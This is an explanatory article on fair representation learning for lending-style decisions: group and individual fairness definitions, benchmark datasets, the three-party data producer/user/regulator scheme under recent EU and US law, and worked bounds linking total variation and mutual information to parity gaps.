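# Fair representation learning: transforming input data so that later classifiers treat groups equally

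## Background: group fairness and the points at which it can be imposed

Fair representation learning methods change data about people before anyone trains a machine learning model on it. They aim to make any model trained on the changed data give similar results for different groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. Other approaches work on one model at a time, either by adding a fairness condition to its training or by correcting its decisions afterwards. All of these approaches rely on a small set of numerical definitions of fairness.

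Suppose a bank has features X (income, debts, years in the current job, postcode) for each loan applicant, and a sensitive attribute S, the group membership on which the decision should not depend. In this example, S is 0 or 1, for two ethnic groups. The true label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank's model produces a prediction Ŷ, and the bank lends when Ŷ = 1. Fair representation learning adds a step before the bank trains its model. A function called the encoder turns X into a representation Z, a new set of values for each applicant, and the bank trains its model on Z instead of X. Any model later trained on Z is called a downstream classifier.

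Suppose that 100 people from each group apply and that the bank, without any encoder, decides as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 54 | 30 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 6 | 6 |
| All approvals | 60 | 36 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

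### Definitions that compare groups

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. The bank approves 60% of group 0 and 36% of group 1, so its gap is 24 percentage points.

The formula for parity does not include Y, so parity is easy to check but also easy to satisfy badly. The bank could close the gap by approving 60 people from group 1 at random. On average, 24 of them would repay and 36 would default, and a reliable applicant from group 1 would have no better chance of approval than an unreliable one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, warn that a firm might do this on purpose, to build up a bad record for a group and so justify turning it away later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016),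 in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that it can also happen unintentionally, when a firm has little data on one group and predicts poorly for it. They also object that parity can rule out even perfect predictions. When base rates differ, a bank that foresaw every repayment would approve 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, which violates parity.

The four-fifths rule compares the same two rates as a ratio. If group 0 has the higher rate, the condition is:

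Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) ≥ 0.8

The bank's ratio is 36/60, or 0.6. The bank would have to approve 48 people from group 1 to reach the 0.8 threshold. When approvals are rare, the difference between two rates can be small even though their ratio is low. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

The rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring and promotion, though researchers apply its arithmetic to decisions of any kind. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office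 of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the guidelines' interpretive portions in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed to bring Y back in. Their equalized odds condition compares people who have the same true label:

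Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 0 this means equal false positive rates (approvals among those who would default). For y = 1 it means equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates. The bank meets neither condition, since it approves 15% of defaulters in group 0 compared with 10% in group 1, and 90% of repayers in group 0 compared with 75% in group 1.

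Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. If the bank approved 36 of the 40 repayers in group 1 instead of 30, it would approve 90% of repayers in both groups and satisfy equal opportunity. To satisfy equalized odds as well, it would also have to approve 9 of group 1's defaulters instead of 6, which would add three bad loans. Alternatively, it could approve fewer of group 0's defaulters.

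With both changes made, the bank approves 45 people from group 1 and 60 from group 0. Equalized odds holds exactly, but the ratio of approval rates is 0.75, still short of four-fifths. The positive predictive value, which is the share of approved applicants who repay, also remains unequal, at 90% in group 0 (54 of 60) and 80% in group 1 (36 of 45). Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, report proofs that, outside trivial cases, no classifier can equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values simultaneously. Anyone who cleans a dataset "for fairness" therefore has to decide which of these quantities the cleaning should equalize.

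### A definition that compares individuals

Every condition so far concerns averages. An applicant from group 1 who would have repaid and gets turned down has no complaint under any of them, provided the totals come out right. Dwork and colleagues start from pairs of people instead. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and individual fairness is the condition that for every two people x and x′:

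D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

The d on the right measures how different the two people are for this decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The D on the left measures how differently the classifier treats them. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. A hard cut-off breaks the condition when two similar people fall on opposite sides of it, because one is certain to be approved and the other to be rejected. Dwork and colleagues therefore use randomized classifiers.

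Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the similarity metric d or a civil rights organization might propose it, but they count its availability among the hardest parts of their framework. Chouldechova and Roth consider this a serious obstacle because people would have to settle much of what fairness is before they could agree on who is similar to whom. Group definitions need no such agreement, and anyone with the data can check them. This partly explains why most research on fair classification uses them, even though they offer individuals only weak protection.

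### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

Deleting S and training on the remaining features does not fix a biased model, because other features predict S. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants from group 1 live in the north of the city and 80 of the 100 from group 0 live in the south. Guessing an applicant's group from the postcode is then right 80% of the time. Without using S, a bank that lends to everyone in the south and nobody in the north approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Its ratio of approval rates is 0.25, far worse than the original 0.6.

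Dwork and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding" for information about group membership that other features carry. In redlining, a well-known way of exploiting it, lenders deny or limit financial services in certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives a retail example. When Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, its service area excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities.

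Deleting the postcode as well does not help the bank much. A long record of someone's behavior online can reveal their group even if no single column does, and Dwork and colleagues stress that this encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody is aware of it. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so removing his own preference from his profile would have hidden very little. The bank could in principle delete everything that correlates with S, but Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) note in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that this might drastically reduce how useful the data are, because the same features often help to predict Y. For example, income differs between ethnic groups in many places, and a bank can hardly judge a loan application without it.

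The remaining option is to keep the features but alter them so that they contain less information about S and still some about Y. This normally requires the S column, if only to find out which combinations of features predict S.

### Three points at which to intervene

Pre-processing methods change the training data by editing the labels, the features or the weight of each record, or by replacing the input X with a learned representation Z. The model is then trained as usual.

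In-training methods leave the data as they are and add a fairness constraint or penalty to the objective that the model optimizes.

Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model. Hardt and colleagues do this by applying a different, sometimes randomized, score threshold to each group, so their method requires each person's value of S when a decision is made.

Fair representation learning is a kind of pre-processing. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to LFR ("learning fair representations"), a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues. LFR aims for demographic parity while representing the original data as well as possible, and it has become a standard baseline.

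### The datasets that recur

Researchers test nearly all of these methods on a few public tabular datasets. The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and South German Credit (a later version of German credit) as the field's de facto benchmarks, despite their problems. The figures below for Adult, German credit and COMPAS come from Le Quy and colleagues. Those for the ACS tasks, which use data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, come from Ding and colleagues and cover the whole United States in 2018.

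| Dataset | Records | Label to predict | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | New offense within two years | Race, sex |
| Heritage Health | Depends on how researchers assemble the claims | Hospital stay or burden of illness | Age |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex, age |
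| ACSPublicCoverage | 1,138,289 | Public health insurance | Race, sex, age |
| ACSMobility | 620,937 | Same address a year ago | Race, sex, age |
| ACSEmployment | 3,236,107 | In employment | Race, sex, age |
| ACSTravelTime | 1,466,648 | Commute over 20 minutes | Race, sex, age |

Heritage Health consists of insurance claims from a contest to predict hospital stays.

The German credit dataset is very small for comparing methods. Researchers commonly hold back 20% to 30% of a dataset for testing. Here, a 20% test set has 200 people, about 62 of them women, so changing the decision for one woman moves the women's approval rate by about 1.6 points. Small differences between methods on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

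The COMPAS dataset is named after a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica claimed in 2016 that the tool was biased against Black people because, among those who did not reoffend within two years, Black people had received systematically worse scores than white people. This is a complaint about false positives, and so about equalized odds. Chouldechova and Roth point out that data of this kind record arrests rather than crimes, and that there is reason to think arrests skew towards minority populations that the police watch more closely. Equalized odds is defined using the recorded label Y, so a classifier can satisfy it perfectly and still reproduce this skew.

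Adult has drawn the most criticism, partly because it is so widely used. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The data are old, from a 1994 survey, but the income threshold is a worse problem. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States, but the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted that no woman in the data earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right almost nine times in ten. A standard logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, which reverses the usual pattern of models doing worse on disadvantaged groups.

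To find out how much this matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. At each setting they trained a standard model (gradient-boosted decision trees) and applied one fairness method from each stage: LFR, an in-training method, and the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with the threshold near $25,000, close to the median income of the time, than with it near $50,000. A method that appears to achieve fairness on Adult with little loss of accuracy may do so largely because of the $50,000 threshold chosen in the 1990s.

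Ding and colleagues offer the ACS tasks as a replacement. These are much larger, cover every state over five years, and vary in difficulty. On ACSMobility, boosted trees reach 75.7% accuracy, while always predicting the more common answer reaches 73.6%, so a fairness method can lose only about two points before it does no better than that baseline. The same fairness method had very different effects in different states, and when Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall.

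## Who cleans the data, who uses it, and what the law allows

The case for fair representation learning is stronger when one party cleans the data and another party, which is not fully trusted to be fair, makes the decisions. A bank that learned the encoder and also trained a model on its output would gain little from the extra step, since it could add a fairness constraint to the model instead.

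### From two parties to three

Dwork and colleagues already described two parties, a data owner who holds people's records and a vendor who wants to classify those people. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) propose that in practice an impartial party or a regulator could supervise the step that turns people's records into representations, and any number of vendors could then build classifiers on these for their own objectives. They also note that the framework of Dwork and colleagues, besides lacking a similarity metric, produces representations only for a fixed set of people and has no procedure for anyone new. A lender, for example, needs a function that also works on each day's new applicants.

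The LFR method of Zemel and colleagues learns such a function. In their explanation of its design, an impartial party builds the encoder and a vendor may use only its output. However, the training objective also rewards accurate prediction of the vendor's labels, Y, so the impartial party needs those labels and fits the encoder to one vendor's task.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) removes Y from the encoder's training and adds a third party. A data producer cleans the data, a data user trains a model and uses it to make decisions, and a data regulator checks fairness. In the paper's lending example, these are a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority.

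The bureau learns the encoder from X and S for a sample of people. It then sends the bank cleaned records Z of past borrowers, which the bank matches with its own records of who repaid (Y) to train a model. When someone new applies, the bureau computes Z from that person's X and sends it to the bank, which decides whether to lend. The bureau therefore takes part in every loan decision, even though it learns the encoder only once.

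| | During training | When someone applies |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau (producer) | Sees X and S, learns the encoder | Sees X, computes Z |
| Bank (user) | Sees Z and Y, trains the model | Sees Z, produces Ŷ |
| Authority (regulator) | Receives the bureau's fairness guarantees | Sees no individual records |

The bureau also gives the bank an estimate of how much the cleaning might reduce accuracy. In this version, Z has the same format as X, so a cleaned income is still an income that a loan officer can understand.

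Keeping Y away from the bureau has two advantages. A bank may refuse to share its repayment records, which are often commercial secrets. The bureau also cannot edit labels it does not have. Some pre-processing methods do edit them, and McNamara and colleagues object that a bank has no reason to predict an edited label well, because it makes money when borrowers actually repay.

### Why not leave fairness to the user?

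The main reason to have a separate body clean the data is financial. Demographic parity can lead a bank to turn down good loans or make bad ones, so a bank that judges its analysts by default rates can expect them to neglect parity. Giving the job to a bureau that earns nothing from the loans removes that conflict of interest. McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, adds that the split can provide checks and balances even between departments of one organization.

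Someone who wants a dataset to pass as fair also has an incentive to test it with a weak model, as McNamara and colleagues point out. Suppose group 1 consists of young people in the north and old people in the south, group 0 consists of everyone else, and all four combinations of age and area are equally common. Testing age and area separately shows no link to group membership, but a decision tree that uses both recovers the group exactly. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the producer should offer a guarantee that covers every possible model, and such guarantees exist for demographic parity.

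The third argument is that cleaned data can be reused. Zemel and colleagues hoped that a single clean representation would make any classification algorithm fair. A bureau could then give the same cleaned file to mortgage lenders, card issuers and insurers, and a statistics office could publish data without knowing in advance who would use it or why.

Cleaned data can be reused only if they keep enough information for tasks the producer did not anticipate. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many recent papers for judging a method mainly by fairness and accuracy on a single task, the same one that guided the encoder's training. This rewards encoders that keep only the features relevant to that task. Such an encoder can score very well and still be useless to a customer with a different task, so good scores on these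 benchmarks are little evidence that the data can be reused.

### Types of user and the cost of mistrust

How much the arrangement helps depends on what the user wants. An indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care how they differ between groups. A malicious user, whom McNamara calls adversarial, wants to discriminate and will give up accuracy to do so. A fairness-seeking user would voluntarily weigh accuracy against fairness. Cleaning the data limits how much the malicious user can discriminate and prevents the indifferent user from discriminating by accident. The fairness-seeking user does not need this limit but loses the same information as the others.

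McNamara and colleagues call this loss the cost of mistrust. To define it, they first need a score for a decision rule h that combines accuracy and fairness. The accuracy part is a weighted count of mistakes, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection:

R_Y(h) = (1 − c) · Pr(Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) + c · Pr(Y = 0, Ŷ = 1)

The fairness part, R_S(h), treats each decision as a guess about group membership. An approval counts as a guess that the applicant belongs to the favored group, and a rejection as a guess that they do not. R_S is the weighted error of these guesses, calculated in the same way, with its own value of c. A high R_S is good, because it means that the decisions reveal little about who belongs to which group. The combined score, for which lower is better, is:

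R_YS(h) = R_Y(h) − λ · R_S(h)

Here λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The cost of mistrust for an encoder f is the best score anyone can reach with the cleaned data minus the best score a trusted user could reach with the originals:

cost of mistrust = min over g of R_YS(g ∘ f) − min over h of R_YS(h)

The notation g ∘ f means applying the encoder f and then the bank's rule g. The cost is never negative, because a trusted bank with X could run the encoder itself and then do anything it could do with Z.

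In the earlier postcode example, 80% of southerners belong to group 0 (here the favored group) and 80% of northerners belong to group 1. Suppose the bank has no other information about its applicants, and the bureau hides the postcode by giving everyone the same Z. Let λ and both values of c be one half.

- If 80% of southerners and 60% of northerners repay, a trusted bank with the original data would approve everyone. The bank with the cleaned data can do the same, so the cost of mistrust is zero.
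- If 80% of southerners but only 20% of northerners repay, a trusted bank would approve the south and reject the north, for a score of 0.05. The bank with the cleaned data has to approve everyone or reject everyone, and scores 0.125 either way. The cost of mistrust is 0.075.

McNamara and colleagues prove that, in general, a trusted user loses nothing by using the encoded data if and only if their best decision is the same for everyone the encoder maps to the same value.

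The second case also shows that the loss from mistrust depends heavily on λ, a weight people may disagree about. The trusted bank's rule leaves a demographic parity gap of 60 percentage points, while the cleaned data reduce it to zero. Under the formula, the cleaning is still a loss, because the bank's errors rise from 20% to 50% of applicants and λ gives fairness only half the weight of accuracy.

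A bureau that never sees Y cannot calculate the cost directly, but it may be able to limit it. Suppose that Z has the same format as X, and that similar people have similar chances of repaying and of belonging to each group. Let l_Y be the most that the probability of repayment can change per unit of distance between two people's features, and let l_S be the same for the probability of group membership. Then:

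cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ · l_S) · E‖X − f(X)‖

The last factor is the average distance the encoder moves a record. If l_Y is 0.4, l_S is 0.8, λ is 0.5 and the average distance is 0.1, the cost is at most 0.08.

The bureau can measure the average move without labels. The constant l_Y is harder to obtain because it describes how Y depends on X, so the bureau has to assume a value or ask the bank for one. If repayment changes abruptly, for example where a benefit stops at a certain income, l_Y is large and the bound is too loose to be of much use. Hiding S more thoroughly also tends to require larger moves. When McNamara and colleagues put more weight on hiding S in tests on Adult and COMPAS, their estimate of the largest gap any user could produce shrank, but the average move grew.

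Large moves can also harm individual fairness, since the encoder may push two similar applicants apart. McNamara and colleagues give a bound on this harm. Suppose the encoder moves at most 5% of people by more than a distance ε, and the bank applies to Z a rule that was individually fair on X. Then the difference in treatment will exceed the original allowance d(x, x′) by more than 2ε for at most 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

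### Weak points of the arrangement

The scheme keeps ethnicity, the sensitive attribute S, from the bank, but the bureau still has to collect and hold it. This creates a large, sensitive database that may not have existed before.

The bureau also has to be honest and competent. It calculates its guarantees from a finite sample, and the authority has to accept them or obtain X and S to check for itself. A bureau that sells data to banks has a conflict of interest, since customers will probably pay more for lightly cleaned data that predict repayment better. The authority then has to trust the bureau instead of the bank, which can still be an improvement because a few bureaus are easier to inspect than hundreds of lenders.

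A bank that wants to be fair can't check equal opportunity on its own, because the check requires both the labels Y and group membership S, and the bank has only Y while the bureau has only S. A bureau that never sees Y can promise limits on the demographic parity gap or the ratio of approval rates, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds. McNamara also considers producers who do see Y, which solves this problem but loses the advantages of keeping the labels private.

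Banks also know things about applicants that did not come from the bureau, such as the name and address normally included in a loan application. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, show that the guarantee can fail when a user combines data from several sources. In the age-and-area example, if one supplier provides ages and another provides areas, neither file alone reveals anything about group membership, but the two together reveal it completely. The guarantee covers only decisions based on Z, so someone has to make sure that the bank uses nothing else.

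Maio and Chaintreau also find that reuse can be expensive. In their model, a data broker publishes one dataset for many advertisers and must ensure that each of them picks a demographically balanced audience. To hide group membership, the broker has to make people from different groups look identical, so every advertiser must treat them identically. With one advertiser this is easy, since the broker can match a woman who is a good prospect with a man who is one. But if ten advertisers have unrelated interests and each is interested in half the population, two people chosen at random have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of suiting exactly the same advertisers. In the model, the cost of fairness grows linearly with the number of firms, while the added cost of hiding group membership grows exponentially. The model assumes unrelated tasks, and the costs would be lower for, say, ten mortgage lenders,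 who all want to know much the same thing.

Their alternative is to publish data that reveal something about S but make each advertiser's most profitable audience a balanced one. In their model this usually recovers the added cost in full. But the broker has to know how the firms make money, and a new firm with different aims could use the same data to choose an unbalanced audience. The method also doesn't protect against a malicious user, who by definition will sacrifice profit to discriminate.

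McNamara accepts that separation is not always worthwhile. If a bank reports its decisions to a regulator that can punish unfairness, society may do better to let the bank see S and decide for itself how to balance fairness against accuracy. The credit bureau in the example is hypothetical, and McNamara and colleagues ran their tests on public datasets rather than with a working lender. McNamara's two case studies with Australian data, on repeat domestic violence and university students' results, are also research exercises rather than reports from a three-party service in operation.

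### European law: using sensitive data to correct bias

A producer in the European Union must first establish whether it may hold S. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of a new provision of the EU's AI Act, lists the categories: race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetics, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometrics used to identify someone. The list doesn't include sex or age, so a bureau that cleans data to equalize results for men and women faces only the GDPR's ordinary rules, while one that does it for ethnic groups needs an exception.

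Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission. Organizations that deploy such systems now have it too, as do providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to an exception in GDPR Article 9(2)(g).

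The European Union attaches six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The organization limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organization deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
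- Its records explain why it needed them.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities advised lawmakers to allow such processing only where "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. The final text uses those words for every organization it covers.

The ban on sharing fits the division of roles, since the bureau never needs to send S to the bank. But it also stops a bank that has collected its customers' ethnicity under Article 4a from passing this information to a bureau for cleaning, so the bureau has to find its own lawful source. If Z is cleaned so badly that the bank can work out ethnicity from it, the bank has in effect received some of the information that the bureau was not allowed to share.

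An encoder that needs S only during training keeps working after the bureau deletes the data, so it is easier to reconcile with deletion. But applicants change over time, and a bureau that wants to check two years later whether Z still hides ethnicity will need new ethnicity data and a new justification. The article does not specify when a bias counts as corrected in a system that stays in use.

It is also uncertain whether Article 4a covers a bureau that sells only cleaned data, because the article applies to providers and deployers of AI systems and models. The bureau would probably be covered if its encoder counts as an AI system or model, but a simple statistical adjustment might not count.

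The GDPR itself may also change. On October 21, 2026, member states agreed on their negotiating position for a separate "data omnibus" that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The omnibus is not yet law.

### American law: less data and less enforcement

In the United States, a lender may not have S. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions include home loans, for which lenders must request some of this information so that regulators can monitor them, and lenders' tests of their own compliance. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act added small-business loans to the exceptions and requires lenders to keep the answers from underwriters where feasible. This separation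 resembles the one between data producer and data user, but within a single firm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, narrowed its Section 1071 rule in 2026, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026).

A lender that does obtain S must avoid disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. In one version of LFR, Zemel and colleagues give each group its own feature weights, so two applicants with identical finances but different ethnicities can receive different representations, and one may get a loan while the other does not. A court could easily see this as disparate treatment, even if the purpose was to help a disadvantaged group. An encoder that applies the same function to everyone, without S among its inputs, looks safer. But its designer still used group membership to choose the function, and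 a plaintiff could object to that.

Recent policy increases this risk. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that its fair-lending work now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A technical document that describes separate settings for Black and white applicants might count as such evidence. A new CFPB rule also prohibits or restricts the use of characteristics such as race and sex to target lending programs at underserved groups, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, as Volkova reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

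Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because it disproportionately harms one group. The doctrine, which Regulation B had included as the "effects test" since 1977, gave lenders their clearest legal reason to care about gaps in approval rates. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB's new rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August,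 as Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

This leaves federal regulators with little role in the three-party scheme for US lending. A credit bureau can still certify that no decision based on its data will produce a large gap between groups, but the main federal agencies no longer ask lenders about such gaps under ECOA. Mortgage lenders have somewhat more reason to care about them, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

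The courts may still overturn the CFPB's rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued to challenge it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law. Until they decide, a US lender that adjusts its data by group faces some risk of a disparate-treatment claim and gets less legal protection in return than it would have a year earlier.

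## Why hiding group membership constrains every classifier

If a data producer releases a representation Z from which nobody can guess group membership S well, no classifier that uses only Z can have a large demographic parity gap. This holds even for classifiers that nobody has built yet, because any decision rule that favors one group can also serve as a guess about who belongs to it.

Suppose the credit bureau's encoder replaces each applicant's record with one of three codes, A, B or C, and the bank sees nothing else. The codes have these probabilities in the two groups:

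| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### The largest possible gap

The bank has to choose which codes to approve. Approving everyone or no one leaves no gap, and there are only six other choices. As in the fairness score R_S, each choice also serves as a guess about who belongs to the favored group. The last column below gives the guess's balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups.

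| Codes approved | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Gap (points) | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Balanced error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

No choice produces a gap above 10 points. This maximum is the total variation distance between the two rows of probabilities, where E stands for any set of codes:

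TV = max over E of |P(Z ∈ E | S = 0) − P(Z ∈ E | S = 1)| = ½ · Σ |P(z | S = 0) − P(z | S = 1)|

The sum runs over all values z, and here it gives ½ · (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. A classifier that uses only Z approves some set E of values, so its demographic parity gap is one of the differences over which the maximum is taken. The largest gap such a classifier can have therefore equals TV.

The link to guessing takes one more step. Take a classifier that approves group 1 at least as often as group 0, and guess that everyone it approves is in group 1. The guess is wrong for approved members of group 0 and rejected members of group 1, so:

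balanced error = ½ · [P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0 | S = 1)] = ½ · (1 − gap)

If the classifier favors group 0, the same argument works with the guesses reversed. A classifier with a large gap is thus a good guesser of S. Conversely, a bank can turn any good guesser into an unfair classifier by approving the people it assigns to one group. Putting the two together:

largest gap = TV = 1 − 2 · (lowest balanced error)

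In the example, the limit on the gap is 1 − 2 · 0.45 = 0.1. McNamara and colleagues prove this limit for all decisions made from Z, and *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) derives it by treating the guesser as an adversary. A malicious bank can produce a gap as large as the limit, but an ordinary bank's gap may be much smaller. For example, if people with codes A and C repay and people with code B default, the most profitable rule leaves no gap.

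The error rate has to be balanced because ordinary accuracy can hide a leak when one group is small. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group 0. Even among people with code C, only 14% are then in group 1, so the most accurate guess is always "group 0", which is right 90% of the time with or without the codes. Z therefore appears to contain no information about S when judged by accuracy, but a bank that approves only code C still has a gap of 10 points between the groups. Balanced error is lowest when the guess is "group 1" for every code whose share of group 1 is above the overall share. This includes code C, with 14% against 10% overall.

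Madras and colleagues show that the limit also holds for classifiers that approve people with some probability, so a bank cannot get around it by randomizing. The same reasoning bounds the difference between the groups' average scores or prices. If a bank sets interest rates between 5% and 15% using only these codes, the two groups' average rates can differ by at most one percentage point, a tenth of the range.

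Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that no known function connects total variation with the parity gap, so they do not use total variation to bound the gap. The proof above contradicts that claim, since the two are equal in the worst case. Their sounder result is that a classifier's gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), where Ŷ is the decision and S is the group. This also shows that the most unfair classifier is the one whose decisions covary most strongly with the group.

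### Why the four-fifths rule needs its own bound

A bank that approves only code C accepts 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The gap is 10 points and the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Approving both B and C also produces a 10-point gap, but the ratio is 0.83, which passes.

McNamara and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for the ratio. Let η be the largest share of group 1 found at any single value of Z, that is, the maximum of P(S = 1 | z). Then, for classifiers that favor group 1:

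lowest possible ratio = [P(S = 1) · (1 − η)] / [P(S = 0) · η]

With groups of equal size, η is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6 at code C, and the lowest ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. No classifier can go below this, because its ratio is a weighted average of the ratios at the codes it approves. The bureau also has to repeat the calculation with the groups swapped, which gives exactly 0.8 at code A.

Even when the total variation distance is low, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates can be zero, because a classifier can accept only people with a very rare code. Suppose the encoder gives 1% of group 1 a fourth code, D, instead of code C, and never gives D to anyone in group 0. The distance is still 0.1 and the best balanced error is still 0.45. But a bank that approves only applicants with code D accepts 1% of group 1 and nobody from group 0, so its ratio is zero.

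If the groups are of equal size, every classifier satisfies the four-fifths rule only when each group makes up between 4/9 and 5/9 of the people at every value of Z. This condition also limits the gap to 1/9, or about 11 points, but limiting the gap to 11 points does not guarantee any minimum ratio.

### A bound from mutual information

Many methods limit a different quantity, the mutual information between Z and S. It measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero only if the two are independent:

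I(Z; S) = Σ over s of P(s) · Σ over z of P(z | s) · ln[P(z | s) / P(z)]

The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. In the three-code example with groups of equal size, the pooled probabilities P(z) are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The inner sum is 0.0081 for group 0 and 0.0076 for group 1, so I is about 0.0078 nats, out of a possible 0.69. For equal groups:

gap ≤ √(2I)

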